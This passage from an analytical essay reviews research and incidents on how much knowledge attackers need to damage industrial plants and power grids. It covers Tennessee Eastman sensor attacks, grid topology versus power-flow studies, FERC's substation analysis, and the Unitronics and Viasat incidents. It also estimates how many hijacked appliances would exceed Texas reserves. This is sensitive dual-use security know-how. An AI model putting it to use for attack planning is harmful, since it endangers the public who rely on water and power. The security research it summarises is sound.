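The two minutes cover only computing time. The attacker must already know how the plant behaves, and McLaughlin and McDaniel say their tool is not for those who don't. They suggest several ways to learn this, including watching machinery in plain view, reading vendors' published sample programs, and asking a junior employee. The tool handles on-off devices and timers, so it suits a sequence of filling, mixing and draining better than continuous temperature control.

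In *Towards Reverse Engineering of Industrial Physical Processes*, Ceccato, Driouich and colleagues simulated three stages of a small water treatment plant that researchers in Singapore use for security exercises. Each of the three tanks had its own controller. The team recorded the controllers' memory once a second for six hours, or about a dozen of the plant's half-hour cycles. They then used software to find regular sequences of events and rules that always held in the data.

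From the recordings they identified which stored values were water levels, each tank's upper and lower set points, and which commands coincided with a rising or falling level. They also found that the second controller was sending requests to the first. They could not tell where water entered or left the system, whether pipes connected the tanks, or which devices handled inflow and which outflow. For example, they could see that the first tank's level rose whenever a certain command was on, but not that the command ran a pump on the inlet.

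The study covers a single case, so it gives no success rate. The researchers designed the method for water tanks, and they say an attacker should know beforehand whether a process is slow or fast to choose how often to take readings. People who had a full description of the plant also had to turn the software's output into conjectures about it. Ceccato and colleagues warn that such software may produce an overwhelming number of rules. Their software considered only simple linear relations among at most three variables, and many physical processes are not linear.

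Standard parts may save an attacker more labour than analysing readings does. *A Methodology to Measure the “Cost” of CPS Attacks* (CPS are cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment), by Rosso, Allodi and colleagues, mentions that Green later worked on a tool that recognises vendors' library code inside a controller's program. A block of library code does the same job in every plant that uses it, so an attacker who has identified it once already knows part of what the next program does. Some site-specific knowledge therefore becomes knowledge of a product, but how the owner connected the block to the pipes is still specific to each site.

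### Stopping a plant with only a diagram

*Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues, 2022) challenges the view that an attacker needs detailed knowledge. The test plant was Tennessee Eastman, a simulated chemical works that control engineers have shared as a test problem since 1993. The attacker had only an abstract diagram of which sensors and set points feed which control functions, and which valves those functions drive. The diagram did not show whether a sensor measured temperature or pressure, what the plant made, or how much pressure its reactor could withstand.

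The researchers searched the diagram for structural features that programmers regard as weaknesses in software, and used them to choose one sensor whose readings the attacker would falsify. They counted the choice as a success if it was one of the three sensors whose false readings stopped the plant fastest. They tested this on two control schemes for the same plant, in 748 runs covering two and a half years of simulated operation.

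On the first scheme, the method chose one sensor, which was always among the three fastest. A random choice would have succeeded about 18 per cent of the time. On the second scheme, the method proposed three sensors, one or two of which were among the fastest, depending on the kind of false reading. A random choice would have been right 30 per cent of the time, so in the worst case the diagram hardly helped.

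Knowledge of the diagram mainly made the attack faster. In the simplest runs on the first scheme, falsifying any one of 15 of the 16 sensors eventually stopped the plant. An attacker choosing at random would have needed more than two and a half hours on average, and one with the diagram about eleven minutes. The time saved matters if operators are likely to notice and respond, but the simulations included no operators. They also assumed that the attacker could already change a sensor's readings.

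Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it shut down the simulated plant. The plant stops when it exceeds one of its operating limits, so every successful attack ended with the plant's protection working as designed. They concluded that preparing an attack is easier than people had thought. That is true for disrupting the plant, but it is not evidence about breaking the reactor, because the attacker did not know the reactor's limits and the plant shut down first.

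An attacker could copy such a diagram from the owner's files, though it might be out of date, as many documents at American nuclear stations were. At some sites, an attacker could also build one from network traffic. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues recorded seven weeks of traffic in more than 20 buildings at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and automatically assembled a diagram with 4,771 elements. The buildings used BACnet, a protocol whose messages explicitly describe control loops. Industrial protocols usually transmit only values, so the same approach would recover much less from a typical refinery.

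The knowledge attackers needed also varied widely in real incidents. Of 25 attacks between 2010 and 2020 that had a physical effect, Rosso and his co-authors rated nine as needing no special knowledge of control systems and twelve as needing some knowledge of the equipment or the type of process. Only four required attackers to understand how the controls at the specific site acted on the process, and most of those were attacks on electricity systems.

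Rosso and colleagues note that this partly differs from what Green and colleagues argue. But ten of the 25 attacks were on building systems, which are much simpler than a chemical plant, and an attack needed only some physical effect to be included. The ratings are also one researcher's judgments from public reports, which often lack technical detail, although a second rater checked a sample of five and mostly agreed.

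### What recordings of normal operation leave out

A single water tank can show the limits of learning from recordings. Suppose an intruder finds a year of historian data in which the level rises by 2 metres an hour whenever inflow exceeds outflow by 10 cubic metres an hour. The tank's area is therefore 10 ÷ 2 = 5 square metres, and the intruder can predict that a net inflow of 5 cubic metres an hour would raise the level by 1 metre an hour. The prediction will be good between 2 and 4 metres, because the control loop has kept the level in that range all year and every reading comes from there.

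Suppose the inflow continues after the level passes 4 metres. The intruder calculates that the water will reach 5 metres in half an hour. But a safety switch at 4.3 metres might shut the inlet after nine minutes, or an overflow pipe at 4.5 metres might carry the surplus away. Neither device shows up in the recordings, because the water has never been that high. A tank without them would have produced the same readings all year, so no analysis of the readings can tell the two tanks apart.

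A hand valve is hidden in a different way. If a maintenance crew half closed a valve on the outlet pipe before the recordings began, every reading includes its effect. The intruder's predictions will be right, but the intruder will not know whether a valve or a narrow pipe is slowing the water. If an operator then opens the valve, the tank will empty faster than predicted.

Recordings cover normal operation, and damage happens outside it. Controls are meant to keep a process away from its limits, so the better a plant runs, the less its historian contains about what happens at those limits. Krotofil and her co-authors list knowledge of how equipment fails as one of the requirements for an attack on a physical process, and a well-run plant produces few examples of failure.

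Other sources can fill part of the gap. In Ceccato's simulated plant, the third tank's readings never exceeded 9, but the controller's memory held an upper set point of 10. Alarm limits in a controller's program could likewise reveal levels the process has never reached, and long recordings may include start-ups, faults and safety tests. However, the settings of a separate safety system may be out of reach, and those of a mechanical float switch are not stored anywhere on the network. General engineering knowledge also helps, since a tank that normally runs between 2 and 4 metres probably has its rim not far above. That is enough to expect a spill, but not to know when it will happen or whether something will prevent it.

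Some harm also falls within a plant's normal operating range. Krotofil and her co-authors give prices for paracetamol of 1 euro a kilogram at 98 per cent purity, 5 euros at 99 per cent and more than 8,000 euros at 100 per cent. Spoiling a product slightly need not take any vessel near its limits, so the plant's own recordings would be a better guide to this than to breaking equipment.

An attacker can change something and watch the response instead of relying on recordings. Ceccato and colleagues describe earlier work by Winnicki and others, who disturbed a simulated process slightly and watched how the controls brought it back. Each disturbance has to be large enough to produce a visible response and small enough not to raise suspicion. Small disturbances show how the process responds near its usual state but reveal little about its limits. AI agents that learn by trial can explore much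 further on a simulator, where a failed attempt does no damage, but at a real plant a failed attempt might cause a shutdown, as happened twice at Petro Rabigh.

### Intruders who collect process data

Intruders were stealing industrial documents long before these experiments. Krotofil and colleagues date spying on industrial and research organisations to 2006 or earlier, and describe a large campaign against oil, energy and petrochemical companies from 2009. The spies seemed especially interested in design documents, formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies steal such material from one another for commercial reasons, so the thefts alone do not show that anyone was planning sabotage.

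In another campaign they cite, the malware used OPC, a standard interface through which control equipment from different makers shares data, to list the connected devices and send the details back to the attackers. Investigators had found no component for controlling the equipment. Green and colleagues regard OPC as a likely path for attackers because it can spare them the work of matching addresses to names. OPC is useful to the plant's own engineers for the same reason, so an owner cannot simply switch it off.

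In its annual review published in 2026, Dragos described attackers mapping control loops, that is, working out which sensors, controllers and actuators act on one another. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a diagram containing much the same information. An intruder who has this information knows where to interfere to stop a process quickly.

The intrusion at the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, shows that small utilities are targets too. Dragos reported in 2025 that Volt Typhoon, a group the US government links to the Chinese state, had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days before it was discovered in late 2023. The intruders took information about the control systems' operating procedures and the layout of the grid. Dragos did not report any disruption, and the theft does not establish what the group intended to do with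 the information.

Operating procedures and layout data contain information that a process historian lacks. Procedures often describe what staff should do when equipment fails, which may never have happened during the recorded period. Layout data can show where lines and substations are and how far a repair crew would have to travel. Someone with both could form a reasonable idea of how the utility would respond to an outage, provided that staff follow the written procedures.

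## Public maps of the power grid and the search for its critical points

The intruders at Littleton took the layout of a small utility's grid from inside the utility's network. The large grids that link whole regions are easier to map because their lines and substations are visible. In 2009 two Chinese researchers seemed to show that a map was enough to find a grid's critical nodes, the points whose loss, alone or with a few others, would cause a widespread outage. Power engineers rejected the result, and the dispute showed how much information about a grid a map leaves out.

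### A paper that reached Congress

A paper by Jian-Wei Wang and Li-Li Rong of Dalian University of Technology appeared online in *Safety Science* in March 2009. Vijayan (2009), in *DHS to review report on vulnerability in West Coast power grid*, reported that Wang had used publicly available information to model how the parts of the western US grid connect. An attack on a small part of the West Coast grid could apparently bring down all of it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to examine how realistic the model was, according to Internet News' *U.S. Reviewing Cyber Threat to Power Grid*.

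Larry Wortzel cited Wang's paper in *China's Approach to Cyber Operations* (2010), his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 10 March 2010. The committee had called the hearing mainly to discuss Google and Chinese censorship. Representative Ed Royce of California said that Chinese researchers had published a paper on "how to attack a small U.S. power grid subnetwork", then asked Wortzel about other matters. Eleven days later the New York Times reported on the alarm that the paper had caused. *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid*, a post on CPS-VO, a website for researchers, opens with the question of whether cyber-physical security is "the new biological warfare". According to an opinion column in the Sun Journal, Wang said he wanted to reduce the grid's weaknesses and had published the paper as a warning.

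Wang and Rong treated the grid as a network of points, such as substations and power stations, joined by lines, with each point carrying a load. In such a model, when a point fails, its load passes to its nearest neighbours. Any that cannot carry the extra load also fail, and the failure may spread across the network.

They concluded that attacks on lightly loaded points could cause disproportionately large failures. This was surprising, because a minor substation in a residential neighbourhood has little power to pass on. Albert and colleagues had used similar map data in 2004 and found that the heavily loaded points mattered most. Paul Hines, a power-system engineer at the University of Vermont, worried about how governments would respond to the new result, and told ScienceDaily (2010) that building walls around the least-used substations would be "a massive waste of resources".

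### Where the power goes when a line fails

When part of a power grid fails, the electricity it carried spreads over every available path, divided according to the electrical properties of the lines, so the failure can overload a line a hundred miles away.

Suppose three identical parallel lines carry 900 megawatts (MW) from a group of power stations to a city, 300 MW each. One line fails, and the other two carry 450 MW each. If each line has a limit of 400 MW, both are overloaded. Their relays may disconnect them, or the hot wires may sag into trees, and the city loses its supply. If the limit is 500 MW, the city keeps its supply, but a map shows the same three lines in both cases.

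The outcome also depends on the time of day. If the city needs only 600 MW at night, each line carries 200 MW, and losing one raises the other two to 300 MW, which even the lines with the lower limit can carry.

The lines may also differ from one another. Engineers often approximate the power on a line from point *i* to point *j* as (θᵢ − θⱼ) / Xᵢⱼ, where θ is the voltage angle, which measures how far the alternating voltage at one point runs ahead of the voltage at another, and X is the line's reactance, roughly its resistance to alternating current. Parallel lines have the same angle difference because they share the same end points, so each carries power in proportion to 1/X. If the third line has twice the reactance of the others, it carries half as much power as each of them, and the lines carry 360, 360 and 180 MW. When one of the first two fails, the remaining lines carry 600 and 300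 MW, so the 500 MW limit that was enough for identical lines is exceeded.

Grid operators do these calculations constantly. They normally try to run the system so that it survives the loss of any one line, so with three identical lines limited to 400 MW each, they would send the city no more than 800 MW. A large blackout therefore usually takes several failures close together, or conditions that the operators did not foresee. A map does not show how much margin operators have left on a given day.

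### Testing maps against flows

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared the two approaches on the same networks in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* Topological models use only the pattern of connections. The networks were 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with 29,261 points in all, and a standard test network with 300. They removed up to ten points from each network, choosing them at random, by number of connections, by number of shortest paths running through them, or by the most or least power carried.

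They then measured the damage in three ways. Two measures came almost entirely from the map: the average distance between points, and the share of generators that a typical point could no longer reach. The third was the size of the blackout in a model of electrical flow. The model recalculated the flows after each failure, switched off badly overloaded lines, and repeated this until no more lines failed. If the grid had split into pieces, the model adjusted the generators in each piece and cut off customers if there was still too little power.

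Removing the ten points that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for ten random points and 5 per cent for the ten that carried the least power. In this test, an attacker who relied on Wang and Rong's prediction about lightly loaded points would have done less damage than one who chose at random. Wang and Rong had measured load differently, so the test does not repeat theirs exactly, but Hines and colleagues concluded that the prediction was wrong.

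The researchers did not publish both a map-based and a flow-based ranking of substations, so their results do not show how closely the two would match. They correlated blackout size with the share of generators that became unreachable in each simulation. Across all simulations, the correlation was 0.477, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The map-based measure therefore accounted for about 23% of the variation in blackout size (0.477 squared). The correlation ranged from 0.138 to 0.621 depending on how the researchers chose the points to remove. Many removals that barely affected the connections on the map caused very large blackouts. Which way of choosing points did the most damage also varied among the three measures.

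Still, the map was of some use, because removing points chosen by their connections did more damage on average than removing random ones, whichever measure the researchers used. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues later found something similar in their simulated chemical plant, where a diagram of the control loops alone helped an attacker choose a sensor. A grid map can also narrow the search, but it is a poor guide to what will happen if a particular substation fails.

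Hines told ScienceDaily that in the flow model, removing the substation with the most flow caused the biggest failure on average, but in a number of cases caused hardly any blackout. He said that working out how to make the grid fail "takes an incredible amount of information". His co-author Seth Blumsack said that someone who only wanted to disrupt the grid could do so, since much of it is out in the open, but that blacking out half the country would be far harder than the earlier models implied.

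The flow model was itself a simplification. It used the linear formula above, and in a few areas the researchers had to raise the limits of lines that were already overloaded in their data. They also simulated each area separately, so the 72 per cent applies to areas with between 336 and 1,473 points. A blackout of that size in one area would leave most of the eastern United States supplied.

### Data that the public does not have

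Hines and colleagues used a planning model from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the industry body that sets reliability standards. They requested it from the US regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), under its procedure for restricted information. The model included power flows and line limits but not locations, which had been deleted, so the researchers could calculate how a blackout would spread but not which towns it would affect. Wang and Rong had used only data on the grid's connections.

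Engineers without such access can build a substitute. A group at Texas A&M University has made large synthetic grids from public information and statistics about real networks. They resemble real grids in general features such as line length and loading, and anyone can use them because they contain no real lines. They are good for testing software, but they do not reveal the critical points of the actual grid and were not intended to. A synthetic network can be realistic in every statistic and still have its weak points in different places from the real one.

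### The regulator's nine substations

In early 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, then FERC's chairman, told his staff to identify the critical substations in the US grid and simulate their loss. The Wall Street Journal reported the result in March 2014. According to a summary by the public radio station KTOO (2014), saboteurs could black out the entire grid for months by disabling as few as nine of the country's 55,000 substations. Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014) gives the total as 45,000, perhaps because the two counts include different kinds of substation. The Journal did not publish the list of critical substations, but FERC's acting chairwoman, Cheryl LaFleur, still criticised it for publishing the findings, according to Courthouse News' *FERC Blasts WSJ for Reporting Blackout Risk*.

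The main objection to Wang and Rong does not apply to FERC's study, which calculated electrical flows. *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the agency's written answers to Senator Lisa Murkowski, names the staff who ran the power-flow software and describes the leaders of the work as electrical engineers with decades of industry experience. FERC left its method, software and assumptions out of the public answers and sent them to the senator separately, so outside engineers cannot check its figure of nine.

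People who had worked on the study disagreed about how much of its data was public. Wellinghoff told investigators that he considered the study unclassified because it drew on public sources. His staff said the model included information from industry that FERC had long restricted as critical energy infrastructure information, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015). FERC's rules define this as detailed engineering, design or vulnerability information that could help someone plan an attack, and they exclude information that simply gives a facility's general location. Both accounts may be partly right, because a model can combine public locations with restricted limits and flows.

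The strongest criticism came from the US Department of Energy, whose officials decided in August 2014 that the study was not classified. They objected to its assumptions that all the targeted power stations were running at their peak, that every safety system meant to prevent such a collapse had failed, and that nobody could rebuild a lost substation. Even then, they wrote, the grid would not be lost entirely but would split into "islands of power", separate parts that keep running on their own generators. The department's Office of Inspector General concluded that FERC's staff had in effect discredited their own study by telling the department that its scenarios were hypothetical.

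This criticism undermines the claim that the whole country would go dark, but it does not establish how many people would lose power or for how long. The department did not publish a simulation of its own. FERC also had a reason to play down its results, because it wanted to keep showing them to utilities, many of whose staff had no security clearance. That spring, two of the department's experts had thought the material might be classified, but they changed their minds after FERC gave them more information.

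The assumption that a substation is lost for good fits an attack with explosives better than one through a network. The Ukrainian operators could reclose their breakers by hand within hours. Even physical attacks do not always cause an outage. In April 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation, but officials avoided a local blackout by rerouting power. To cause the outcome in FERC's study, a network intruder would have to know which substations mattered and find a way to break equipment at all of them.

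### Restricting the maps

FERC's finished study would have been more useful to an attacker than any of the data that went into it. One senior FERC official wrote that it would be "a very nice road map to someone planning such attacks". FERC handled it carelessly. Staff labelled copies inconsistently, and someone removed a personal laptop containing parts of the analysis from the building without authorisation. Investigators counted 106 signed confidentiality agreements, but not every official who saw the material had signed one. They also confirmed that FERC had no way to punish former employees or outsiders who disclosed it.

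The Department of Energy had recommended that FERC ask Congress for clearer powers. In December 2015, Congress exempted critical electric infrastructure information from public disclosure in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act. FERC had also ordered grid operators in 2014 to draft standards for guarding their most important equipment, a form of protection that does not depend on secrecy.

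In spring 2023, on the advice of the Department of Energy, DHS moved the location data for electrical substations from its public collection of infrastructure maps to a restricted portal. Users now need credentials that show their work supports the homeland security mission, and those outside the federal government need a federal sponsor. The public collection closed in August 2025. NAPSG Foundation's *Navigating the HIFLD Transition* (2025), a presentation by a group that promotes mapping for emergency services, notes that most of the collection's contents are still available from the agencies that produced them.

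The 2023 decision restricted access to facility locations, which FERC's older definition had not covered. It makes compiling a national map slower, but people can still see the substations and may have copies of data they downloaded before the change. It also makes work harder for emergency planners, who use infrastructure maps to coordinate help across state and county borders and to check their own records.

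Flows and limits are better protected than locations, but the people who run the grid need access to them. An intruder in a utility's control room could read many of them from the operators' screens and see which lines were under strain at the time. The screens would cover the utility's own network and perhaps part of its neighbours'. Working out which few substations could bring down a whole region would take the same information from many companies, or a copy of a planning model like the one Hines and colleagues borrowed.

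## Identical devices in many places: controllers, home appliances and satellite modems

An attacker who wants to black out a particular region or wreck a particular refinery has to learn how that grid or refinery works. An attacker with no particular target could skip much of this work by picking a product that thousands of owners have bought and attacking every copy within reach. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work each additional site takes once the attacker knows the product.

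### The cost of the next site

Suppose an attacker has a budget *B*, spends a one-off sum *F* on learning a product and building a tool for it, and then spends *c* on learning each site. The number of sites within reach is

n = (B − F) / c

An attacker who has 100 person-weeks and spends 20 on development has 80 left for individual sites. That is enough for 10 sites if each takes 8 person-weeks, or 80 sites if each takes one.

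An attacker can also do more work at the start to reduce the work at each site, as Stuxnet's developers did when they wrote a routine to read the engineers' labels. If raising *F* from 20 to 60 weeks cuts *c* from 8 weeks to 1, the attacker reaches 40 sites instead of 10 with the same total effort. For a single plant the extra work is wasted, because the simple tool takes 28 weeks in all and the elaborate one takes 61.

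The formula assumes every site is equally hard to attack, although attackers can start with the easiest. It also leaves out the defenders, who may fix the weakness after the first few attacks, so an attacker who wants many sites has to reach them quickly. Most importantly, it leaves out harm, since *n* only counts sites. Putting a message on a screen may take minutes per site, while breaking a pump may still take the full 8 weeks, even if the controller is as widely sold as the one Triton targeted.

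### Unitronics controllers in 2023

Unitronics is an Israeli company whose small controllers, with built-in screens, run pumps at many waterworks. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which US and Israeli agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, broke into these controllers at water facilities in several US states. According to CISA (2023), the controllers were open to the internet and the intruders used default passwords. The group chose its targets by the controllers' manufacturer, and the message it left on the screens, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *US, Israeli security agencies warn of Iranian IRGC executing malicious cyber activity*, called all equipment "made in Israel" a legitimate target.

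CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, later updated) reports at least 75 compromised devices, at least 34 of them in the US water sector. On some devices, the intruders replaced the owner's program with their own and changed settings to make it harder for the owner to regain access. Overwriting a program stops whatever it was doing, so the intruders did not need to know what the original program did.

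The best-known victim was the water authority of Aliquippa, a small city near Pittsburgh. Stanish (2023) reported in *Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa hacked by Iranian-backed cyber group* that the group had taken control of one booster station, which regulates water pressure for two townships, and that an alarm went off at once. According to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), the authority took the system offline and switched to manual operation, and there was no known risk to the drinking water. WaterISAC (2023), the water industry's centre for sharing threat information, told its members that the incident did not appear to be isolated.

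Local press reported in December 2023 that about 180 households in County Mayo, Ireland, had gone without water for two days after the same group attacked the controller of a small private water scheme's pumping system. The effects were worse than in Pennsylvania, although the method was much the same, probably because the owner took longer to get the pumps running without the controller.

In the cost model, both *F* and *c* were close to zero, because every device still on its factory setting had the same password. The attackers reached many sites with almost no knowledge of any waterworks. They also had little control over the result, which ranged from a defaced screen to a loss of water supply.

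### Air conditioners and water heaters

A grid has to match generation to demand from second to second. When demand jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. If it drops too far, relays disconnect the generators to protect them, which makes the shortage worse. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (*BlackIoT*, 2018) asked whether an attacker could cause this by taking over many internet-connected air conditioners, heaters and ovens and switching them on together.

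Soltan and his co-authors simulated a sudden rise in demand on two grid models. The first was a standard test network with nine connection points and 315 MW of demand, which roughly represents the western US grid in miniature. A 30 per cent rise disconnected all its generators in under ten seconds. The second was the Polish grid at its summer peak of 2008, with 21,000 MW of demand. A 1 per cent rise there set off a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86 per cent of demand went unserved. They argued that an attacker causing such a rise would not need to know the grid's layout or operating details, and could repeat the attack until it worked.

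Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise on a model of a real, unnamed North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The model included the grid's automatic protections, and no version of the attack caused a general blackout.

| Study and grid | Change in demand | 1-kilowatt air conditioners needed | Simulated result |
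|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, nine-point model | +30% | about 90,000 | all generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland in 2008 | +1% | about 210,000 | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand unserved |
| Huang and colleagues, North American region | +1% | about 822,000 | no protection needs to act |
| Huang and colleagues, North American region | +10% | over 8 million | automatic cuts of 5% of demand, grid stays up |
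| Huang and colleagues, North American region | +30% | about 24 million | deeper cuts, parts of the grid drift to different frequencies, no general blackout |
| Huang and colleagues, North American region | −30% | about 24 million | a quarter of generation disconnects, then the frequency settles |

The most important protection is under-frequency load shedding. When the frequency falls past set thresholds, relays cut off blocks of customers, sparing hospitals and similar sites, so that the remaining generators can meet demand. In Huang and colleagues' study of the same nine-point model, a 15 per cent rise in demand disconnected every generator when there was no load shedding, but all the generators and lines stayed in service when relays cut 15 per cent of demand. Each round of cuts also switches off some of the appliances the attacker controls.

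The two studies also treated overloaded lines differently. The Polish simulation disconnected a line as soon as it carried more than its rated capacity. Real relays allow some overload for a time, because a hot line sags but usually keeps working. Huang and colleagues also doubted the Polish result because a grid that collapses after a 1 per cent rise in demand was probably not meeting the rule that it should survive the loss of any one line or generating unit, including the largest. In Texas, that rule meant holding at least 2,700 MW in reserve, when 1 per cent of peak demand was about 700 MW.

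The reply is the better guide to a well-run grid, but it is somewhat optimistic in places. Its simulated relays ignored any current below twice a line's limit, and Huang and colleagues mention that a sagging line may touch a tree but did not simulate this. They also assumed that every protection works as designed, though they acknowledge that some past blackouts grew because one did not. The 10 per cent case would still cut off 5 per cent of that region's demand, about 4,100 MW, which is enough to leave a great many homes without power.

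*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), one of whose authors had co-written the reply, returned to the question. On a model of the New England grid, attacks spread evenly over all locations succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of simulated cases, whatever the number of appliances. An attacker who knew the particular grid and its condition at the time succeeded far more often, with fewer appliances. This weakens the claim that no knowledge of the grid is necessary. The attacker has to learn about the network, though not about the homes it connects.

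Grid operators can prepare for such attacks too. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, a later paper by the 2018 team, describes ways to set each generator's output so that a sudden change in demand does not overload any line, or so that operators can clear an overload in time.

### Solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Many connect to the internet so that owners, installers and manufacturers can monitor and adjust them. Inverters give an attacker more control than air conditioners do because they can also change reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between source and load and helps maintain voltage.

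Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, searched a commercial index of internet-connected machines and found 66,379 solar devices in more than 150 countries. Judging by version numbers, at least 11,826 appeared to run software with known vulnerabilities, though some of these may not be possible to break into.

They then checked the exposed inverters on the Hawaiian island of Oahu one by one and added them to a published model of the island's grid. Together they could supply 41.1 MW, less than 4 per cent of the model's peak demand of 1,100 MW. In the worst cases, an attacker controlling all of them could push the voltage at 18 of the grid's 37 connection points below 80 per cent of normal, against a lower limit of 90 per cent. Six of the 89 lines could be overloaded by up to 12 per cent. Voltage that low can overheat motors and transformers, and protective equipment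 may disconnect customers to prevent this.

These figures are upper bounds. The researchers calculated the most harmful settings separately for each line and connection point, so the results do not describe one attack that harms all 18 points at once. Raymaker and colleagues write that the bounds depend only on physics, not on what the attacker knows. To come near them, however, an attacker would need the information the software had, including a full model of the grid and the state of every generator on it. The study therefore shows how much an expert could do with a small amount of solar capacity, but gives little indication of what an intruder could do after merely finding 41 MW of badly protected inverters.

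In Australia, where rooftop panels at times supply up to three quarters of the power in some states, the concern is frequency. Hui, Karumba and colleagues (2025), in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, studied a year of market data from one state. They used a standard formula for how fast the frequency changes when generation and demand differ:

rate of change = (f / 2) × (ΔP / K)

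Here *f* is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power, and *K* is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. If a 50-hertz grid loses 300 MW while its machines store 15,000 megawatt-seconds, its frequency falls by 25 × 300 / 15,000 = 0.5 hertz each second until reserves make up the difference. With half the stored energy, it falls twice as fast. Rooftop panels have no spinning parts, so reserves have less time to respond when solar supplies much of the grid's power.

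Operators size their reserves for accidents such as the failure of a large power station. Hui and colleagues found times when the reserves available to replace lost generation equalled only 10 to 15 per cent of rooftop solar output, so an attacker could exceed them without controlling most of the panels. They still answered "yes-and-no" to whether inverter attacks threaten the wider grid, because they found a significant effect only when the attack was carefully planned. A milder, natural disturbance occurred in March 2021, when a fast-moving bank of cloud cut rooftop generation in Western Australia by about 300 MW within minutes. The frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, still well above the 48.75 hertz at which the state's automatic power cuts begin.

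Their model treats the whole grid as one large machine with a single frequency. Huang and colleagues had criticised an earlier appliance study for the same simplification, because parts of a badly disturbed grid can run at different frequencies. The results are better evidence that reserves are low at midday than of what a blackout would look like.

The inverters also vary. In the worldwide survey the most common brand, Germany's SMA, accounted for only 8.8 per cent of the exposed devices, and more than half had no recognisable brand. Somebody attacking them through their own web pages would have to incur the development cost *F* again for many different products. Manufacturers' cloud services could reduce that repetition, because an intruder in one platform could reach every inverter the platform manages. Hui and colleagues point out that most of the companies in an inverter's supply chain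 can reach it through such platforms, and that a single brand held 23 per cent of the Australian market in 2022.

### Satellite modems and German wind turbines

An attack in 2022 took that central route, though its target was a communications network. On 24 February, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat stopped working in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. According to Viasat, the attackers entered through a badly configured remote-access device, moved to the part of the network used to manage the modems, and sent many of them legitimate management commands that overwrote their memory. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia, and most observers think the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian military communications.

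Some of the modems connected about 5,800 wind turbines, most of them in Germany, to their manufacturer, Enercon. The turbines had a combined capacity of about 11,000 MW. Enercon could no longer monitor or reset them remotely, but they kept generating because each turbine's own controller measures the wind and adjusts the blades without the satellite link. Restoring the link took weeks because technicians had to replace or repair equipment at the sites. In the meantime, a turbine that stopped with a fault might need a visit.

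The attackers almost certainly knew nothing about the wind farms and didn't need to, but they did have to learn one site in detail, Viasat's management network. In the cost model, the work of learning that site belongs in *F*, and each modem after that took almost no extra effort. An attack this broad can disrupt only what the shared device does. The modems carried messages, so the turbines lost communications.

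Stopping the turbines would have been far more serious. The continental European grid keeps fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of about 3,000 MW. At a third of full output, the 5,800 turbines would have been supplying about 3,700 MW, and losing that all at once would have used up those reserves. But the attackers would have needed to send working commands to the turbines' controllers, which requires knowledge of Enercon's product and its remote-control system, though not necessarily of each wind farm.

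### When the units add up

At the waterworks, each site was harmed separately. Aliquippa's booster station would have failed in the same way even if no other controller had, and the attackers gained nothing physically by reaching several states. Units on a power grid all affect the same frequency, so losses that would each be trivial can add up to a disturbance that no single site could cause. The attack then depends on the units' combined power and on whether they all change within seconds, before the reserves respond.

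Exceeding the Texas reserve of 2,700 MW would take 2.7 million air conditioners of 1 kW each, or 540,000 water heaters of 5 kW, all in Texas and all idle when the command to switch on arrived. Even then, the first consequence would be automatic cuts to some customers. Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and other devices used in attacks in 2016, had about 600,000 devices worldwide. Shutting down about 1,350 wind turbines of 2 MW each, all running at full output, would also exceed the reserve. Attackers need fewer devices when each one is larger, and those who struck some thirty Polish energy sites with shared equipment in December 2025 chose larger units.

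The same uniformity can help owners, since one change by a manufacturer may protect every copy of a product. Raymaker and colleagues found that the number of exposed devices from the American maker Enphase fell from 451 to 394 between two scans about four months apart, and the company confirmed that it had been working to take them off the public internet. Over the same period, 64 per cent of all the exposed addresses from the first scan stayed online. Hui and colleagues expect about 40 per cent of Australia's rooftop inverters to be more than 15 years old by 2045, and makers may no longer send updates to devices that old.

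## Poland in December 2025: one attack on some thirty energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturer and tried to erase data on computers at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They stopped a turbine at a smaller heating plant, but the staff blamed a contractor, and the public did not learn the cause until August 2026. No customer lost heat or electricity.

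Most of the public evidence comes from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, covers the farms, the large heating plant and the manufacturer. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published that August, covers the smaller heating plant.

### Wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm of this kind sends its electricity to a small substation, where a transformer raises the voltage for the distribution grid. Nobody normally works there, so the distribution company relies on a remote terminal unit (RTU) to monitor and control it. The substation also has protective relays, a local computer that displays its condition, and devices that carry messages between the RTU and the company.

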